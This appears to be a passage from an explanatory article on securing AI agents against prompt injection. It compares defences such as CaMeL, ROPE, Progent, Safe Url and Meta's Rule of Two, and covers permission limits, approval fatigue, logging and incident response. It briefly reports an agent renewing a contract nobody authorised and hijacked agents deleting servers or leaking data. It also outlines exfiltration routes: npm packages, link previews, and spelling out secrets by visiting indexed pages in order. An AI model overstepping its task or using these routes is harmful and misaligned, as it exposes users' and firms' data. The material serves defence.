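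*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) criticises Progent for showing unrestricted outside text to the model that updates the policy. The solver in Progent's current version limits the damage, because a fooled model can't add permissions unnoticed. But the solver can't determine whether an added permission is a good idea. In the example, permission to use Slack and permission to email an outsider are both expansions, and someone still has to approve one and refuse the other.

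### Where the guarantees stop

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users must specify and maintain security policies. Willison finds this worrying, since he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's system for cloud permissions after two decades of working on application security. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar point about Progent, whose guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies by hand.

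One rule can also be too strict for some requests and too lax for others. Xiang and colleagues examine CaMeL's policy for payments in AgentDojo, which requires the user to supply the recipient. The policy would block a legitimate request to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the account number is in the bill. It would allow an attack on the request "Pay Joe back for the bouquet of flowers". The user has named Joe, but the agent may look up the price on the web, where a planted page can inflate it. The agent would then use the right tool for the right task but pay too much, as in the refund tests by Zhang and colleagues at Amazon.

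Fixed plans fail when the next step depends on what the agent reads. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to download last week's sales figures from an address that no longer works. With a fixed plan, it would keep trying the old address instead of looking up the new one. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each error message determines what the programmer should examine next.

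A plan can include branches for foreseeable problems, but an attacker who controls a branch's condition can choose whether that branch runs. Some plans also need many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans contain an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

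In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. According to Xiang and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, which helps explain why CaMeL did well in its original tests.

Approval requests are another weak point, because CaMeL relies on the employee to notice that an unfamiliar address is wrong. In 2023, Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as they could. The CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue among the system's unsolved problems.

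### Letting a model judge within limits

Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents in changing environments must be able to revise both their plans and their policies. They also argue that code alone can't always decide whether a revision is legitimate. A program can detect that an agent is trying to download data from a new address, but judging whether the address is relevant to the user's task requires understanding the task.

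One proposed design would let a language model make some security decisions, but limit what it reads and what it may decide. When judging a proposed change, the model would receive a structured record of it, such as the old and new addresses, and never the web page that prompted it. An attacker would have much less opportunity to persuade the model, though the new address could still be the attacker's.

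In another proposal, a model writes a small checking program before the agent uses a page. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the correct cell of the results table. Instructions in the surrounding paragraphs would have no effect, but a false number in the cell would still pass the check.

Xiang and colleagues would have the user resolve ambiguous requests, because even a very good model cannot know what a particular person means by "urgent emails" without asking or learning from earlier answers. They accept that their approach cannot provide a complete formal guarantee, and aim instead to stop simple attacks and make the remaining ones require more effort. Their paper supports this with worked examples rather than test results.

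### ROPE and trusted sources

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps language models out of the final check but lets the rules vary with the request. It starts from evidence that can't be forged by text in an email. For example, a mail system can verify which account sent a message, whatever name appears in the message.

ROPE works in four steps:

1. Before the agent goes into use, its developers list every tool that can change something or send data out. They mark the inputs that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and give each a default rule about where its value may come from.
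2. When a request arrives, a model called the router reads the request and trusted facts about the user's account, but no outside text. It identifies the sources that the user named and adjusts the rules where the defaults don't fit.
3. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything it reads.
4. Before each sensitive call, the software checks that every input with an origin rule matches a value from an accepted source.

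Accepted sources can include the request, messages from verified senders whom the user named, and protected records such as the user's past orders. The agent can change its plan freely, because ROPE checks values and doesn't require a particular sequence of calls.

In the meeting-note example, ROPE's default rule would reject an address that appears only in the note, even though the employee mentioned the note, because anyone with access could have written in it. If Dana is in the employee's contact directory, the router can set the recipient to her address there, and the email can be sent. If she isn't in the directory, the default rule blocks her real address as well as the hostile guest's.

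Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with other defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to revise their plans. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini under standard attacks. DRIFT, one of the defences in the table, predicts the agent's steps from the request and has a language model judge departures from them.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
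|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Spotlighting | 36.7% | 46.8% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| MELON | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ROPE completed 22 of the 60 tasks, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. Across the four models tested, it completed 59% to 84% as many tasks as the unprotected agent, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time or less. ROPE had no such lead over Progent and DRIFT on AgentDojo, where requests specify more of the task. Both also completed a high share of tasks there and let few attacks succeed.

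CaMeL completed none of the 60 requests with any of the four models. Twenty-two of those requests named the action and every value it needed, so uncertainty about what the user wanted can't explain all the failures. The way Ma and colleagues adapted CaMeL to a new benchmark may have contributed. They were testing their own system against its competitors, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

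An automated attacker that rewrote its injections to suit each defence also had little effect on ROPE. However, it had only six rounds of revision, far fewer than the hundreds of attempts in the study by Nasr and colleagues. For inputs with an origin rule, ROPE's design gives stronger assurance than any test. The software never examines the wording of outside text, so no rewording can make it accept a value it would otherwise reject.

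This guarantee holds only if the mail system and other platforms record origins correctly and the developers have listed every dangerous input. An attacker who has taken over the paper supplier's real mail account would pass as the supplier.

The guarantee also leaves some inputs out. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 standard attacks that succeeded against ROPE on the two benchmarks:

- In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel that the attacker was promoting. No tool call was involved.
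- In 21 cases, harmful content went to a legitimate recipient. For example, a user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from it.
- In seven cases, the user had left a sensitive choice entirely to content that an attacker could edit.

The router is another possible weak point. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, and it relaxed only two default rules across the 60 AgentDyn tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, 67 were relaxed and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. When the software prevented routers from relaxing any defaults, no attacks succeeded, but agents with the cheaper routers completed only 15% to 18% of the tasks.

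ROPE is easier to add to an agent than CaMeL, but a firm would still need mail, file and payment systems that give the checker reliable information about where data came from. Progent requires less. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and to the coding agent OpenHands, and attack success fell to around 1%. These runs show that Progent works with existing software, but because they were benchmarks, they don't show how it performs with a firm's own employees and data.

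When nobody was attacking, the agents failed 215 of 411 tasks, and ROPE had refused a call in 96 of those failures. In 83 of the 96, ROPE refused because the value the agent needed appeared only in content that an outsider could have written. For example, one user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the company's account number appeared only in the bill.

If the user's bank kept a protected list of approved payees, ROPE could allow the payment because the account number would come from a trusted source. The amount would still come from the bill, and ROPE's payment rule covers only the recipient, so someone would have to check the amount against the meter or the contract.

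## Limiting and watching what a compromised assistant can do

A firm that cannot rebuild its assistant around a system like CaMeL or ROPE can still limit the damage from a hijacking. The firm can reduce the assistant's permissions, restrict where data can go and keep records that help it respond.

The easiest control to add is a confidentiality rule in the system prompt, but its effect depends heavily on wording. In tests of agents that held a secret, *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that a rule against revealing it "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero. With a rule that named specific behaviours but lacked this general clause, the rate rose to 48.8%. The firm therefore needs software limits that the model cannot override.

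### Seven limits on the office assistant

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, advises placing each control as close as possible to the harm it limits. For example, a payment system should enforce the payment cap, and a code repository should block unsafe changes.

| Control | Change at the fictional firm | What a hijacked assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|
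| Narrow permissions | It can propose code changes but not merge them, and it searches only the folders a task needs | Leak documents from those folders |
| Short-lived credentials | Its repository token expires after 15 minutes | Use the token until then |
| Separate identity | It has its own account instead of the employee's | Anything that account allows |
| Sandbox | Its programs cannot reach the firm's other machines | Corrupt the files it copies in and the results it copies out |
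| Restricted outbound connections | It can email and fetch pages only from an approved list | Leak data through an approved destination |
| Spending limits | A new purchasing tool has a cap per order and per month | Waste money up to the monthly cap |
| Reversible actions | Outgoing mail waits ten minutes, and deleted files go to a recycle bin | Do harm that nobody notices in time |

Permissions should depend on the task as well as the system. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract.

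ClawGuard (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is software that adds task-specific rules to an existing agent. It derives the rules from the user's request before the agent calls any tool, and prompts the user to confirm them. It then checks every command, file path and network destination against a blocked list and a permitted list. The blocked list takes priority, and the user decides about anything on neither list.

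Across five models, ClawGuard cut the average share of attacks that succeeded from 43% to 13% in a test of malicious skills, and from 38% to 10% in a test of poisoned tool descriptions. It stopped every attack in three tests of injected web and local content, where at most 7% succeeded without it.

OpenAI recommends giving each task its own token, which software exchanges for a narrower, short-lived credential when the agent needs access to a particular system. The credential stays outside the context window, so the model can't be made to reveal it. Its short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works, but this setup does little against an attacker who uses the credential through the assistant.

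A separate account lets the firm shut off the assistant without locking out the employee. It also lets an investigator tell whether the assistant or the employee sent an email, but it does not stop an attack by itself.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task needing the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. If the office assistant copies contracts into a sandbox with internet access, malicious code in the sandbox can send the contracts out.

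An agent limited to a short list of approved internet destinations can still leak data. Programmers often let agents reach npm to install packages, but PromptArmor points out that anyone with a free account can also publish packages there. An injection could make an agent publish private data in a package.

A chat program can also make connections that the agent's network limits do not cover. Slack and Telegram fetch a preview when a link appears in a message. PromptArmor warns that if a hijacked agent replies with a link containing private data, fetching the preview sends that data to the attacker before anyone clicks. Willison (2024) notes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a Slack application can turn off previews for the messages it posts.

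Spending limits should cap the total as well as each order. With a cap of $200 per order and no monthly limit, an attacker who gets the assistant to place 50 orders can waste $10,000. Making actions reversible helps with deleted files, which the firm can restore, but not with leaks, because an outsider who has read a contract will still know what it says.

### Matching privileges to the author of the text

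David C's rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Following this rule would limit several of these harms at once.

If the context window contains text from several people, the natural reading is that the assistant may do only what all of them may do:

allowed actions = P(user) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ … ∩ P(author n)

Here P is the set of actions each person may take. An employee may open contracts and create tickets, while a stranger may only write to the employee. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, it may therefore answer the employee but not search for contracts or create a ticket.

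If the assistant read the contracts before the email, the contracts stay in its context window even after the application removes its search tool. The application would need to process the email in a new session, without the contracts.

A firm can loosen the rule by giving outsiders some limited rights. It could let suppliers report a late delivery, as many companies do through a web form with boxes for the order number and the new date. The assistant could then open that kind of ticket after reading the paper supplier's email. A dishonest supplier could still give a false date, but could not use the ticket to send instructions to the helpdesk agent.

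### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs, such as a stranger's email.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data, such as the code repository or the contracts.
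- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally, for instance by editing code or sending mail.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

The office assistant has all three properties. The firm could remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, though an attacker could still get in by taking over a trusted sender's account. Removing B would leave it without the mail and files that make it useful. To remove C, the firm could have it only draft messages for an employee to check and send, though an injection could still put false information in a draft.

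An agent may also change from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. In the same way, the office assistant could research paper prices online and then compare them with the firm's contracts.

Ariel Fogel of OWASP objects that research has already shown attacks working with only two of the properties. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him without naming an attack, so we have to test his claim against other known cases. The magazine also bases its version of the rule on the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and external communication), which is narrower than Meta's version.

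The difference explains why some attacks can work without the whole trifecta. When Zenity's researchers got Gemini to delete cloud servers, the attack did not need to send any data out. But Gemini had all three of Meta's properties, because it had read untrustworthy text, had access to a sensitive system and could change that system.

Cline's bug-sorting agent is a harder case. It read bug report titles written by strangers and could change files, but a developer might have decided it lacked property B because it held no publishing credentials. If the cache it shared with the release job counts as a sensitive system, the agent had all three properties and broke the rule. The rule therefore fails to prevent Adnan Khan's attack only if a developer considers just the agent's own credentials and ignores what its actions can affect.

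Saved notes can cause a similar mistake because Meta applies its limit to each session separately. If the assistant saves a note while reading a stranger's email, the firm has to count that note as untrustworthy input in every later session that loads it.

Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of injection, and says it does not replace least privilege, the principle of granting only necessary permissions. But a diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labelled every pair of properties "Safe". Fogel's objection is a fair criticism of that label.

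### OpenAI's Safe Url

Blocking all external communication would make a web assistant much less useful. OpenAI therefore uses a check called Safe Url to stop ChatGPT from leaking private data through the web addresses it opens. The check looks for addresses that would pass information from the conversation to a third party.

A list of trusted sites would be too weak because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. It would also produce so many warnings that users might stop reading them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that Safe Url checks the complete address instead:

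1. A separate program crawls the public web and records addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent wants to load an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in that record.
3. If the address is there, the agent may load it, since an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
4. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site, or shows the user a warning and asks for approval.

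ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, according to an OpenAI help page. OpenAI says the same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for longer research tasks.

A small amount of data can still get past the check. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how an attacker could use 36 pages already in the index, one for each letter and digit. An agent can spell out a secret by the order in which it visits them, even though every address is public. The attacker has to persuade the agent to make all the visits, and the requests may arrive out of order. Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make the method harder but not impossible.

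This is a serious weakness if the secret is a six-digit login code, but much less serious if the secret is a forty-page contract. Safe Url also does not protect against false information or malicious instructions on pages the agent is allowed to open.

OpenAI's post on the mechanism gives no figures for how many leaks the mechanism stops or how often it interrupts legitimate browsing. The closest outside evidence comes from *The Framing Gap*, in which ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model accessed directly through OpenAI's programming interface leaked up to 100% of the time. The researchers could not tell which of ChatGPT's safeguards was responsible. Zero leaks in 48 trials is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

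### Google's layers for Workspace

Google combines several defences in Workspace, its office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a cycle in which each new attack leads to changes in those defences.

Google's own testers, automated attack programs, paid outside researchers and public reports all supply new attacks. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. A system called Simula then generates variations, and Google uses these to improve three layers around the model:

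- Fixed rules ask users for confirmation, clean web addresses and control which tools an assistant may use in combination.
- Classifiers train on some of the new variations, and Google tests them on others that they have not seen.
- Language models that act as guards get revised instructions.

Google also trains Gemini to ignore injected instructions. The fixed rules are the quickest defense to change because an engineer only has to edit the settings of the central policy engine that applies them. Google can block a particular text pattern at once and retrain the classifiers later. Attackers can reword a blocked instruction, so blocking a pattern is best used as a temporary fix.

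Google simulates attacks on its applications with and without each defence, which is the right way to measure what each one adds. Gavish reports that training has reduced successful attacks but gives no rates. The simulated attacks are also variations on known ones, so a good result would be weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who invents a new approach.

### When people approve requests

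Most of these systems eventually ask a person to decide, and people seem to rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

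The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. They also knew someone was evaluating them, although not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the fall during a session.

The dangerous commands in this study were clearly visible. An approval request could be harder to refuse if it were misleading, for example if a hijacked assistant described sending contracts to a stranger as "complete the expenses check". Ordinary software should therefore write the request from the actual tool call. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected system and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

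The approval request might then read, "Send two supplier contracts to an address outside the firm." This would prevent the assistant from hiding what it is about to send, but it would not help an employee who believes the address belongs to an auditor.

Asking users for approval less often may also help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they were at least reading the plans.

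Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. It uses a language model to review the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools returned. Instructions in an attacker's email therefore cannot reach the reviewing model directly. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted.

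Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The result is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the average success rate was only 0.09% without it. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

### What to record

A log should let an investigator trace an action back to the text that caused it. The left column below follows the minimum record OpenAI recommends, and the right column applies it to the theft of contracts through a false expenses guide.

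| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| The person, agent and task | An employee asked the office assistant about a train ticket |
| Relevant context and policy | The malicious email was in the context window, and policy allowed mail to outsiders |
| Tool call and destination | The assistant called the mail tool with an outside address |
| Approvals and decisions by the software | The software allowed the call without asking anyone |
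| Result | The mail server sent two contracts |

David C suggests that firms may need to log everything the model receives and produces. OpenAI prefers to minimise or redact private content, because a full log creates another store of sensitive data. A firm could keep a reference to each document in the main log and a protected copy elsewhere. It will need that copy if the attacker's web page later changes or disappears.

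Recording only the assistant's answers would miss most thefts. In experiments with a locally run agent, *Silent Egress* (2026) found that checks on the visible answer missed 95% of successful leaks. Monitoring network traffic worked much better and produced no false alarms in the control runs. An attacker can split a secret across several requests, so the firm should examine requests together.

A log viewer should show malicious answers as plain text and load nothing from them. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's log viewer displayed a malicious answer with its formatting after an application had blocked it. When a reviewer opened the log, the viewer loaded an image from the attacker's server and leaked the customer's data.

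Failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds. An outsider usually has to refine an injection, according to David C, and early versions may lead the assistant to call a tool that does not exist or try to open a file it cannot access. Assistants that have not been compromised also make mistakes, so one failure is weak evidence of an attack. Three attempts to email a blocked address, all after the assistant read the same message, are much more suspicious.

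Claude Code uses a similar signal, stopping to ask the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user gets no warning, however, if an attacker has perfected the injection on another copy of the assistant and succeeds on the first attempt.

### After a hijack

OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It stresses that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate jobs, because a stopped agent's token may still work elsewhere, and an action already under way may continue after the firm revokes the token.

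For the office assistant, a sensible order would be:

1. **Stop the agent.** The security team ends the session and pauses scheduled tasks. If other employees may have received the same email, it pauses their assistants too.
2. **Revoke its access.** The team cancels the repository token and every session or credential issued from it, then tests that they no longer work, since a single missed token can be enough, as it was at Cline.
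3. **Remove the attacker's text.** After saving copies as evidence, the team removes the malicious email from every mailbox and deletes any saved notes written since an assistant first read it. It also checks shared files and tickets for copies.
4. **Trace onward effects.** Starting from the time the email first entered a context window, the team examines every message, ticket and code change that followed. If the assistant changed the code, the team has to follow that change to the build server and the customer website.
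5. **Restore service.** The team repairs the damage, closes the route that the attacker used and tests the repair before restarting the assistant with new credentials.

The log should show which harmful actions the software blocked and which took effect. The firm should investigate a blocked email to an outsider, but if an email containing contracts was delivered, the firm may also have to notify its suppliers.

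Fogel argues that monitoring has to work as fast as the agents do. OpenAI would limit automated responses to containment steps the firm has approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous decisions to people. For example, the firm could let software suspend an assistant after repeated blocked calls, but have a person decide whether to shut down the customer website. It should practise both kinds of response before a real attack.

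### What official guidance requires

ETSI, a European standards body, publishes TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A firm that claims to meet the specification has to satisfy its requirements, but adopting it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

In non-binding guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, David C aligns his advice with this specification. He recommends training developers, limiting the system with safeguards outside the model, making injection harder and monitoring for attacks. He also advises against using a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

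OpenAI lists related American work, including an AI Agent Standards Initiative from NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre has also published a summary of responses to its questions about agent security. Neither that summary nor OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a voluntary guide to risks, sets requirements that firms must meet.

A proposed technical method for authenticating agents is at an even earlier stage. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it as a standard. The fictional firm's contract with the assistant's supplier can still require any of these practices, such as short-lived credentials or a complete record of tool calls.
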